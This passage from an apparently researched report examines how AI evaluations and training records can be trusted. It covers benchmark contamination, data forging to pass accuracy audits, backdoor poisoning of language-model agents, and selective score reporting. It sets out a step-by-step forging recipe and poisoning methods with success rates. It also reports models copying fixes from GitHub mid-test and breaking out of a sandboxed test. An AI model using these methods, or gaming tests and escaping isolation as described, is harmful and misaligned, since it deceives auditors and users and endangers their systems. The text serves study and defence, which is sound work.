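All these probabilities depend on the recording program working correctly, even though it runs on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma's proof assumes a cryptographically secure way of checking that program, such as a zero-knowledge system. For speed, the version they built relies instead on obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it is hard to understand or change. They assume that the trainer can't forge the program's behaviour, extract its code, or alter it without invalidating the tape. A trainer that managed any of these might be able to sign any tape it liked. The figure of 1.19 times applies only to the version that relies on this assumption.

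Liu and Sharma gave the software to an AI agent, Kimi K3, and asked it to produce a false tape that would pass. It hadn't succeeded after eight hours. They did not commission a professional security audit. The agent's failure is weak evidence that the software is secure, because a developer with a valuable model could spend months on the problem, use stronger AI models and hire specialists. Putting the recorder in an enclave would make it harder to tamper with, but the verifier would then have to trust the chip, and the developer might be able to attack it physically.

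A recorder outside the developer's control would be better still. Xia and colleagues describe a blueprint by Pierre Peigné, Ky Nguyen and Paul Wang for verifying the largest training runs. It relies on observing the data passing between the machines, through either a physical network tap or a network card that can sign a statement about its own software. Peigné and colleagues say that building taps that can keep up with the network is one of the problems still to be solved. Xia and colleagues know of no published design for hardware that commits to the data as it passes.

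## The case for fresh tests over certificates

Records and proofs describe how a developer made a model, but users need to know how it behaves on questions it hasn't seen. Even if the recorder worked perfectly, and the tape showed that a model had never trained on the 1,000 secret questions about handling solvents, a factory manager who wants to ask it how to store acetone still wouldn't know whether to trust its answers. Supporters of fresh tests think the best way to find out is to test the model on new questions.

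A tester needs much less cooperation than an inspector, because anyone who can send a model questions can test it. If chemists write the questions after training has ended, the model can't have memorised them. The recent history of coding benchmarks shows why people want fresh tests and how hard it is to write good ones.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is a problem that the project's programmers have already fixed. The model gets a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix that passes tests it can't see. Many of the tasks were unfair. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of them and kept 500. This set, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard measure of coding ability.

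In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests as one reason. At least six engineers re-examined each of 138 tasks, or 27.6% of the benchmark, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Most often, the tests required details that were not in the task description. One test requires a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct fix fails if the function has another name.

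The 59.4% figure covers only tasks that OpenAI's o3 model couldn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. Even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, 16% of the benchmark would be faulty. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, gives its earlier estimate of 5% to 10% on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI's other reason was contamination. Its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered roughly which version of the software had introduced the setting.

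To find out how common this was, OpenAI used GPT-5 to test GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 received each task's ID, description, tests and human-written fix, then had 15 turns to elicit what the other model had memorized, adjusting its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much task-specific information each conversation drew out. Because GPT-5 had the answers and might have given them away, another judge checked the strongest cases for hints, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

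All three models reproduced fixes or problem text for certain tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 repeated a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini gave exact details of both the description and the fix when prompted with only a task's ID. This is good evidence that the models had trained on material about those tasks. However, OpenAI didn't report how many tasks each model had memorized, and the fixes also appear in public code that any coding model is likely to train on.

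It is much less clear how far such memories raise scores. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an experiment in which models recalled the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and up to 53% on outside code. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison by pairing each benchmark task with a similar fix from the same project. Across 100 pairs, GPT-4.1 had the right file among its three guesses for 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the others. The 95% interval for this difference runs from −3 to +23 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

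### The recommended replacement

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. It had found less memorisation there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix word for word. The next day a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported an audit of 100 random tasks. Many of the tests barely checked what the task required. One set of tests required the true statement "3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4" to evaluate as false.

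OpenAI then did its own audit, in which AI agents supervised by a researcher marked 200 of the 731 tasks as broken and human engineers marked 249. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* put the share of broken tasks at about 30% and withdrew the company's recommendation of the benchmark. The withdrawal came on 8 July, according to Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026). By then, scores on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

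*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a repaired version released in October, fixed 391 tasks and removed 89, together 66% of the original set. Over half of the repairs mainly concerned the grading software and the test environment, so 66% is not the share of tasks that were broken in OpenAI's sense.

They also caught a model copying the official fixes from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The new version cuts off the internet during the test, though a model can still remember a fix it saw in training. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks.

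Many of these faults have nothing to do with training data, so even a perfect record of the corpus wouldn't have revealed them. They can be large. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified and found that about a fifth of the fixes that had passed were wrong. The leading system fell to fifth place, and its score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%.

### How to detect leaked questions

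A search of the training data for exact wording misses reworded questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data for items that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They found at least one for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of programming contest problems, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The best standard filter would have removed only 6.5% of these matches.

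"Contamination" is too strong a word for some of this. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that turns a list of lists into a single list, and any large collection of code will almost certainly contain one. But reworded questions do affect scores. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the unseen half. With only four such items per 10,000 training examples, about the rate they estimated for real data, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points. Scores on a related test hardly changed, but Olmo 3 was close to chance on that test.

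Even when a fresh test's questions are kept secret, its scores can still be too high if the developer trained on other questions written by the same method.

Publishers can also mark their test files with a unique code called a canary string. Developers can then delete any document that contains the code, and a model that can reproduce it was probably trained on a marked file. OpenAI urges developers to filter strictly for these strings. The method fails when someone copies a question into a forum post without the code.

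Outsiders who can't see the corpus have to look for traces of it in the model, and one way is to test whether the model predicts a set of questions better in their published order. Suppose a publisher lists 500 questions in random order. A model that wasn't trained on the list should predict that order no better than any other. The tester shuffles the questions 99 times and measures how well the model predicts each version and the original. If the model wasn't trained on the list, there is a 1% chance that it will predict the published order best of all 100. The tester needs the model's word probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. The test also wouldn't detect training on the list if the developer had shuffled the questions first.

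Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three other leading statistical methods on 25 models and got the right result in 201 of 335 cases. The most dependable method, which compares a model's predictions on test questions with its predictions on unseen ones, worked well when both sets were of the same kind, but a difference in style between them could be mistaken for evidence of training. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, found that ten detection methods became less accurate or did little better than guessing on models that reason at length before answering.

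Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that detection can't yet replace open records of where the data came from. This strengthens the case for writing new questions, since nobody can reliably certify that old ones are clean.

An easier option is to change the names and numbers in existing questions, then compare the model's scores on the two versions. A much lower score on the new version suggests that the model had learned the original questions or their pattern, unless the new numbers make the questions harder.

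Some developers screen for memorisation themselves. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic excludes problems that show signs of memorisation from its main SWE-bench scores for Claude Opus 4.7. Readers then have to trust the developer's screening.

### What secrecy doesn't prevent

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) divides contamination into five types and argues that keeping a test set private prevents only one of them. The table applies these types to the solvent questions.

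| Type | How it could inflate the score | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The questions get into the training data | Keeping the questions secret |
| Derivative | The model trained on the safety sheets that the chemists used to write the questions | Records of the model's sources, or questions that combine several sheets |
| Temporal | A question asks the model to predict whether a regulator will ban a solvent, and the training data reported the ban | Asking about events that were still undecided when training ended |
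| Distributional | The model trained on thousands of questions with the same pattern | Changing names, numbers and wording, and comparing the scores |
| Acquired | The model finds the answers during the test | Cutting off the internet and reading the log of what the model did |

Whether these count as contamination depends on what the score is supposed to measure. A factory manager would be glad that the model had read the safety sheets, but a chemist who wants to know if it can reason about an unfamiliar solvent would not accept a score that came from remembering those sheets.

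Cutting off models' internet access can also fail. In July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and into another company's systems. Angulo and colleagues report that OpenAI's first account and an independent investigation differ on whether the models reached an answer key.

### Passing an audit with a bad model

Cryptographers have designed certificates of a model's accuracy. The developer commits to a model, then uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that it scored, say, over 95% on the auditor's data, without revealing the model to the auditor. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to cheat such audits without breaking the cryptography, called data forging.

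Their example is an insurance company that wants to deny as many claims as possible but has to pass an accuracy audit. Each claim is a row of numbers, such as the customer's age and the cost of the repair. If the company learns which claims the auditor will use before it commits to a model, it can proceed like this:

1. It puts every audit claim into its training data with the correct decision.
2. For each of these claims it adds near-copies, with one number moved slightly up or down, and labels them all "deny".
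3. It trains a decision tree on the result in the ordinary way.

A decision tree sorts cases by checking whether numbers are above or below set limits, and it keeps splitting until all the training examples in each group have the same label. The near-copies therefore make the tree put a tiny box around each audit claim that deserves payment. The model pays claims inside these boxes and denies all others. A claim described by ten numbers needs 20 near-copies, so 1,000 audit claims need 20,000, which a computer can produce almost instantly.

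A proof of training wouldn't expose this, because the company trained its model correctly on exactly the data it had committed to, and a record of the training run would be accurate.

In one attack, the model scored over 99% on the audit data but under 30% on fresh samples from the same population. The second score was so low because the researchers had deliberately trained that version to give wrong answers. When they used US employment data to imitate the insurer, the model denied almost every fresh case and was still right about 60% of the time, because denial was the correct answer for about that share.

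Comparing the training data with the audit data doesn't help much either. The attacker can add extra copies of the audit claims until the averages match. After the attacker did this, two standard statistical tests found nothing unusual. A similar trick made models that discriminated by sex look fair.

The main results are for decision trees. A neural network trained on the employment data scored 88.8% on the audit set and 69.8% on other data. This gap is smaller but would still mislead a customer. Luck and colleagues didn't test language models, but a dishonest developer of one could cheat more easily by training it on the audit questions and their answers.

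Luck and colleagues also examined nine published schemes for certifying models and found six at least partly vulnerable to data forging. Three are vulnerable as they stand, and the other three are vulnerable if the audit uses public data, which their designers allow. Nicolas Papernot, one of Luck's co-authors, had co-written two of the first three. The proofs in these schemes are valid, but they cover only the audit data, and customers care about how a model handles later cases.

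### Fixing the model before drawing the questions

The remedy is to change the order of events:

1. The developer commits to its finished model.
2. The auditor draws test questions at random from the population that matters.
3. The developer proves how the committed model scored on them.

A developer that commits to a model before seeing the test questions can't later fit the model to them, because the auditor can check that the model hasn't changed. Annex 22 instead tries to make test data independent by keeping staff apart, which works only if people follow the rules.

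The remedy still uses cryptography, though much less than a proof of training does. If the weights are public, a hash of them is enough, without a zero-knowledge proof. One of the nine schemes, by Daniel Kang and colleagues, already worked in this order. It also required both sides to put down a deposit, and a developer lost its deposit if it couldn't prove the accuracy it had promised.

### How many questions an auditor needs

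A model's true score is the share of all the questions in the population that it would answer correctly. The auditor sees only its score on n randomly drawn questions. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, which Luck and colleagues use, the probability that the two scores differ by e or more is at most 2 × exp(−2ne²). Setting this equal to d, the risk the auditor will accept, and solving for n gives:

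n = ln(2/d) / (2e²)

For 95% confidence, d is 0.05 and ln(2/d) is about 3.69. For an error of 3 points, e is 0.03 and 2e² is 0.0018. Dividing 3.69 by 0.0018 gives about 2,050 questions.

| Margin of error | Questions needed for one model | Questions needed for 20 models on the same test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 738 | 1,337 |
| 3 points | 2,050 | 3,714 |
| 2 points | 4,612 | 8,356 |
| 1 point | 18,445 | 33,424 |

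Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions. The 1,000 solvent questions would give a margin of about 4.3 points. The formula is cautious because it holds whatever the true score is. Under a common approximation, a margin of 3 points takes only about 1,070 questions.

An auditor who wants models to be right 90% of the time should allow for test scores that are above or below a model's true accuracy. With 2,050 questions and a pass mark of 87%, a model whose true accuracy is 90% has at least a 95% chance of passing, and one whose true accuracy is below 84% has at least a 95% chance of failing. Models in between may pass or fail.

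All of this assumes that the auditor draws questions independently and at random. Questions that chemists make up are not a random sample of what factory managers ask, and ten questions about acetone give less information than ten about different solvents. The auditor could sample real users' questions instead, if the users agreed.

### Why test questions wear out

Once the audit is over, the developer has usually seen the questions. Its next model is no longer independent of them, so the formula doesn't apply to it.

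Reusing a test causes problems even if the developer sees only the scores, as in the earlier example of 20 versions tested on the same 500 questions. The last column of the table covers 20 models that all existed before anyone saw a result. To be 95% confident that none of the 20 scores is off by more than the margin, the auditor divides d by 20, which raises the number of questions needed by about 80%. This correction is not enough if the developer uses each score to decide how to build the next model.

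Suppose, as an extreme case, that a test has 2,050 yes-or-no questions and the tester reports exact scores. The developer submits a set of answers, changes one, and submits again. The score rises if the new answer is right and falls if the old one was. After about 2,050 submissions, the developer knows every answer and can score 100% without learning anything about solvents. Few developers would be so crude, but a team that keeps whatever changes raise its score is doing the same thing more slowly. The tester can limit the damage by allowing few submissions and reporting only whether a model passed.

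Luck and colleagues suggest that auditors could keep collecting new data, use further cryptography to hide the questions from the developer during the audit, or keep checking the model's answers to real users after its release.

### Objections to fresh tests

New questions take a lot of work. Dan and colleagues' 23 engineers spent 404 hours just reviewing the problems that their audits had flagged in an existing benchmark. If a chemist took an hour to write and check each solvent question, 2,050 of them would take more than a year of full-time work. Companies could greatly reduce this work by sharing a test. If 20 companies committed to their models before the same test day, they would need 3,714 questions between them, compared with 41,000 for separate tests. A body that ran such tests could also register every entry in advance to prevent selective reporting.

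Invented tasks may also be less realistic than tasks drawn from real work. *RoboBugBench* (2026) makes this criticism of DeepSWE, a coding benchmark whose designers wrote original tasks and never published the solutions.

Models may score lower on a new test simply because it is harder than the old one. When SWE-Bench Pro came out, leading models scored about 23% on it, while comparable models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Some of that gap comes from longer and harder tasks, as *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) points out, so the gap can't be used to measure contamination. To separate difficulty from contamination, testers could give both tests to an older model whose training ended before either was published. If its score dropped as much as the newer models' scores, difficulty would be the likelier explanation.

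Fresh tests are weakest against backdoors. If a backdoor is triggered by a phrase that appears in one in a million real questions, a random sample of 2,050 questions has about a 0.2% chance of including that phrase. The model would almost certainly pass, because it behaves normally on all other questions.

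## Does knowing a document's source show whether it is poisoned?

A fresh test would almost certainly miss a backdoor with a rare trigger, so a developer worried about backdoors has to look for the documents that plant them. Supporters of record-keeping and signed data expect provenance to help find these documents, but sceptics reply that a signed, dated and fully traceable page can still be poisoned. How much provenance helps depends mainly on how many poisoned documents an attacker needs and how those documents get into the corpus.

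### How many documents an attacker needs

The figure of 250 documents comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained normal text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the trained model produced gibberish after the phrase and normal text otherwise.

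The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, even though the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion parameters, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the corpus, so a developer can't protect itself by collecting more clean text.

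However, gibberish is more of a nuisance than a danger. The researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without post-training, and they found their pretraining attacks did not survive post-training. A second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, also weakened with more pretraining on clean data, but only slowly.

Post-training gave much less protection in a later experiment. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poison. They then post-trained each model on clean data to make it an agent that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. The attack succeeded if the agent responded to the trigger with a command to download and run a program from the attacker's server. Such a program could do almost anything on the user's machine.

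In some runs the poisoned documents were sample conversations in which an assistant gave the command. In others they resembled routine technical notes and presented the link between trigger and command as a fact. The team also compared two triggers. One was a string of odd characters that an attacker would have to show the agent, for instance on a web page. The other was an ordinary kind of file path that might already exist on the victim's computer. The table shows how often the technical notes worked after all post-training.

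| Parameters | Ordinary file path | Odd characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures count a prompt as a success if the agent gave the command at least once in 32 tries. An agent that gave it 8% of the time on every prompt would score about 93%. Hu and colleagues argue that the measure is realistic, because a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. With sample conversations instead of notes, the figures for the largest model were 3.2% and zero. The notes were more effective, and they are also harder to recognise, which makes them harder to filter out.

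The poisoned agents behaved normally on ordinary inputs. They never gave the command on a standard set of command-line tasks. Before post-training, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on five general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model of the same size.

At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, Hu and colleagues' corpus contained about 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times the 250 used in the other experiment. When they cut the number to 2,500, the odd characters still worked on 1.4% of prompts, but that was in a single training run, and they didn't test the file path with so few poisoned documents. Neither experiment shows that a few hundred documents can make a finished agent do something dangerous.

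### When clean training removes a backdoor

Training on clean data can seem to remove a backdoor completely. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning to plant a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests whenever a certain phrase appeared. Poisoning 90 examples, or 2% of those that teach a model to refuse, was enough to make the backdoor work over 90% of the time. They then trained the models on clean preference data, in which each item marks one of two answers as better. The success rate fell to almost zero in models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, with both of the common training methods they used.

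Similar training hardly affected Hu and colleagues' strongest backdoor, which worked on 92.0% of prompts before the training and 91.3% after. Both teams took their preference data from the same public collection and used it to make models safer. This training taught models to refuse harmful requests, the behaviour that Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor had undone, but few of the examples are likely to have involved file paths or commands. If this explains the difference, clean training removes a backdoor only when it happens to cover the same behaviour.

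Sanderson and colleagues describe their backdoor as deactivated rather than eliminated, and it returned when they also poisoned 1% of the preference data. With both kinds of poisoning, the success rate on the smallest model approached 100% with only about 22 poisoned fine-tuning examples. Poisoning 1% of the preference data alone produced a lower success rate.

This result supports keeping records of who supplied each example. Fine-tuning data and preference data often come from different places, and someone who tested the poison in either set alone could conclude that it did little harm. With these records, a developer can check whether the same people contributed to both.

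### Pages that change after indexing

Stored hashes almost completely stop the attack described earlier, in which someone buys expired domains that a dataset links to and changes the content. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images, for $60. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% of each of the ten datasets they studied, and 0.79% of the most exposed one.

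The researchers knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size. They warned the maintainers of the ten datasets, and the maintainers of six adopted the recommended hash checks.

Hashes don't stop the other attack Carlini and colleagues describe, which exploits the downloadable copies that Wikipedia regularly makes of itself. The copying follows a predictable order, so an attacker can work out when it will reach an article and insert a falsehood just before. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, but the falsehood stays in the copy, whose hash is valid. Carlini and colleagues suggest copying articles in random order, or waiting and applying trusted editors' corrections before releasing the copy. Waiting works because Wikipedia records every edit, so provenance can help against this attack.

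### Text that was harmful from the start

An attacker can also publish harmful text openly and wait for a crawler to collect it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often this would work for comments under other people's articles. They inserted test comments into stored copies of Common Crawl pages, rather than posting on real websites, and ran the pages through text extraction and filtering similar to Olmo 3's.

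1. Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments.
2. The software that extracts a page's text kept 71.9% of the test comments.
3. Of the pages that still contained a test comment, 5.5% passed the filters.

Multiplying these gives 0.13%, so an attacker who tried pages at random would need roughly 190,000 attempts to get 250 documents into the corpus, which is feasible with automated posting. The true rate may be lower, because some sites block automated comments in ways that a stored page doesn't show. Other developers' filters may be stricter or looser.

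Suppose someone comments under a chemistry magazine's article that a dangerous solvent is harmless. No hash would catch the comment, because it was already on the page when the crawler arrived. The provenance record would be accurate but misleading, since it gives the address of the magazine, which published the page but didn't write the comment. An inspector applying ALCOA+ could call the page attributable even if nobody knew who wrote the comment.

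The filters did little to distinguish poisoned pages from clean ones either. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time and pages with planted comments passed 5.5% of the time, a difference Graf and colleagues don't consider significant. The filters look for poor or repetitive writing, so they can miss a false claim that is well written. Some developers also have an AI model rewrite web pages before training. In the team's tests, rewriting removed gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the false claims.

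Graf and colleagues trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included planted comments favouring one company over a competitor. When these comments made up 0.1% of the tokens, the largest model favoured the chosen company in 71.5% of comparisons, up from 52.5% without poison. After fine-tuning on clean data, the figure fell to 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for the model trained without poison.

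Fine-tuning removed more of this effect from larger models than from smaller ones, whereas Hu and colleagues' backdoor grew stronger with model size. A vague preference may fade more easily than a specific rule. Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, but neither team trained a model close to that size.

### Public poisoning campaigns

Several groups are already publishing text that seems intended for AI models. The Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites, has published millions of articles. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by a research unit of the Atlantic Council, found about 40,000 of the network's English pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. The auditors couldn't test whether these pages had influenced a model, because the only suitable large model they had, Llama 3.1 405B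 Base, had a knowledge cutoff of December 2023.

Researchers tested a language model on older propaganda. Given the opening of an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model completed the text almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. But the model reproduced nothing from a fake news site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, even though the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. The crawler saved a Chinese network's pages without their text because of how the network had built them.

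These results show that a page's presence in a public crawl is weak evidence that a model learned from it. A model that fails to reproduce a page may still have trained on it.

A record of the source would have been enough to filter out the RT and Pravda material. Nobody doubted who had published the RT article, and researchers already track the Pravda network's websites, so a developer can exclude both by web address once someone has decided which publishers to distrust.

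Supporters of other campaigns hope to make future AI systems less useful by feeding them enough bad material, according to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*. Poison Fountain, which started in January 2026, gives website owners links to faulty code that they can hide on their pages for crawlers to find. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, relays a claim that Poison Fountain's members work for major American AI companies. It was unclear how many sites would join or how easily developers could filter out the code. Excluding sources is harder here than with Pravda because the code may be on an otherwise trustworthy website.

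A Reddit group devoted to poisoning has gained 46,000 followers since January, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). As an example of success, the article cites a DuckDuckGo AI search summary that falsely stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Search summaries normally draw on pages that the software looks up at the time of the search, so the error probably did not come from poisoned training data. The search company can fix such an error by blocking the page.

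Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no publicly documented case of the most serious kind of attack, in which a hidden backdoor turns many agents destructive at once. Researchers had, however, demonstrated its parts separately. The lack of documented cases is only modestly reassuring, because people have no reason to report a backdoor while it is dormant.

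### Searching a billion documents

Suppose an auditor suspects that someone has planted 250 documents in a corpus of a billion. Each document drawn at random has a one in 4 million chance of being poisoned. The chance that n draws include at least one of the 250 is

1 − (1 − 1/4,000,000)^n

For this to reach 95%, n must be about three times 4 million, or 12 million documents. At one minute each, reading them would take one auditor 200,000 hours, or around 100 years of full-time work. The auditor would also have to recognise the poison, and some of Hu and colleagues' documents looked like routine notes about computer maintenance.

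A program could read the whole corpus, but it would raise many false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one clean document in 1,000, it would flag a million of them. Even if it also found all 250 poisoned documents, only about one flagged document in 4,000 would be poisoned, and there would be far too many flagged documents for people to check by hand. The developer could instead delete everything the program flagged and lose only 0.1% of the corpus.

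The poisoned documents that the program misses are a bigger problem. The gibberish attack failed with 100 documents, so a filter that caught 60% of 250 would have stopped it. But an attacker who expected such a filter could plant 10,000 documents, and the filter would then have to catch 99% of them to leave only 100. Hu and colleagues also conclude that filters would need to catch nearly all the poisoned documents.

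### What records add

Defenders of provenance can accept all this and still argue that records make the other defences work better. For example, an auditor can use them to search where poison is most likely. If 3.4% of the billion documents came from pages with comments, and all the poison was in those, the auditor would need to read only about 400,000 documents instead of 12 million.

Graf and colleagues suggest several ways for developers to use such information. Developers could remove comments before training, or give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. They could also compare copies of the same page from different dates and treat newly added comments as riskier. They could limit how many documents they take from any one website, though an attacker could get around the limit by commenting on thousands of sites.

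All these rules would discard legitimate documents along with poisoned ones. The loss would be most serious in languages with little text online, where Graf and colleagues expect that poisoning may also be easier.

Records are especially useful once someone has noticed a backdoor. If a security team catches an agent contacting an unfamiliar server, the team can search the archived corpus for documents that mention the server's address, then look up what else came from the same websites. Without the archive, the team would have no way to find the cause of the agent's behavior.

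This kind of tracing works only if the team knows what to search for. Hu and colleagues cite research by Wassim Bouaziz and others in which the trigger never appeared in the training data. In such a case, the team might have to search for the command, or for documents that resemble ones it already suspects.

An auditor without access to the training data has to examine the model itself. *ToxScreen* (2026) evaluates four methods of eliciting a backdoor in this situation, assuming the auditor has the model's weights and knows what the attacker wanted the model to do.

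Deleting poisoned documents doesn't repair a model that has already learned from them. DFRLab says the only fix is to retrain the model completely. Further training on clean data weakened some of the backdoors described above, but Sanderson and colleagues' experiment shows that a developer relying on this would struggle to confirm that the backdoor was gone.

A developer that logs the order of its training data could resume from a copy of the weights saved before the first poisoned document. This saves almost no training if the poison is spread throughout the run, because the first of 250 randomly placed documents appears, on average, after only 0.4% of the training. The log would help much more with poisoned fine-tuning data, because the developer could keep the base model and repeat only the fine-tuning.

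### An experiment that would settle the dispute

None of these experiments measured how much provenance adds to ordinary filtering. To find out, a team of attackers could plant poisoned documents in a private copy of a large web crawl, through comments, expired domains and new websites. They would know the defenders' rules in advance, as real attackers often would. One group of defenders would get only the text, while another would also get full records of where each document came from and when it changed. Both groups would have to keep at least, say, 95% of the clean documents.

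The researchers would then train a model on each group's corpus, apply normal post-training, and test both models with the attackers' triggers. They would also need a model trained on the unfiltered corpus to confirm that the attack works without a defense.

If the backdoor survived only in the model from the text-only group, that would be strong evidence that provenance protects against poisoning. If it survived in both models, provenance records would mainly help developers trace and clean up poisoning afterwards. Developers would then have more reason to check an agent's commands before it runs them, as Hu and colleagues advise, for example by asking a person to confirm risky ones. If the backdoor survived in neither model, text filters alone would be enough against that attack.

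In such an experiment, the attackers should start with about 250 poisoned documents and increase the number until the backdoor survives post-training. An attack with 500,000 documents would reveal little about what one person could do with a few hundred. The models should also have well over 13 billion parameters, because existing experiments conflict on whether larger models are easier or harder to poison.

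## Can a reported score be trusted without rerunning the test?

A developer benefits from an inflated benchmark score, unlike when someone else poisons its corpus. The developer also keeps the records that would expose the inflation, as Industrial Bio-Test kept the records that would expose its own problem, and people who read the developer's announcement usually get the score without the raw data.

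### From picking the best result to inventing one

*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) describes 44 ways to make a model look better than it is. Almost all fall short of fraud, and the list includes "outright lies" only for completeness. The paper shows that such practices exist but doesn't estimate how common they are.

The table ranks five kinds of failure from mildest to worst, using the test of 1,000 questions about handling solvents.

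| Failure | What the developer does | Did a model earn the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Selective choice | Tests 20 versions and announces the best score without mentioning the other 19 | Yes |
| Undisclosed settings | Takes its own model's commonest answer out of 32 tries, but gives a rival model one try | Yes |
| Hidden data | Drops 100 questions that the model got wrong and keeps the rest secret | Yes, on an easier test |
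| Altered outputs | Corrects some of the model's answers before marking them | No |
| Invention | Announces a score without running the test | No |

The 32 tries come from Google's launch of Gemini. According to Leech and colleagues, Google compared a Gemini score based on a majority vote over 32 answers with a GPT-4 Turbo score obtained by a different method. Picking the best of several training runs that differ only by chance can also inflate a score. In another of their examples, researchers trained an image classifier from 10,000 random starting points, and keeping the best one produced a spurious gain of 1.82%.

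Proven cases of fabrication are much harder to find. Leech and colleagues' example of an outright lie is a withdrawn claim that GPT-4 had answered a set of MIT exam questions perfectly. A withdrawal shows that a claim didn't hold up, but not that anyone made up the data. The best-documented cases involving large companies concern selection and disclosure.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks language models by votes. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also used in sports rankings. Ignoring ties, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their contests, and a model with a 17-point lead should win about 52%.

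In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on about 2 million of these contests. They found that companies could test several unannounced versions of a model at once and publish only the score of the one they preferred. They counted 27 private versions tested by Meta between January and March 2025, when it was about to release Llama 4. In the same period they found 10 from Google and none from university laboratories. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with these companies and had complained to the site about how seldom it showed Cohere's model to voters.

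Luck alone can inflate the best score, as in the earlier example of 20 equally good versions of a model. If each score has a standard error of 11 points, roughly that of Cohere's own entries, the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 22 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues never saw the scores of Meta's private versions, so they can't say how much Meta gained.

In a small test, researchers entered the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

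Arena, which runs the site, replied that the two scores for the same model differed by no more than statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that enters twice and publishes the higher score is exploiting that noise.

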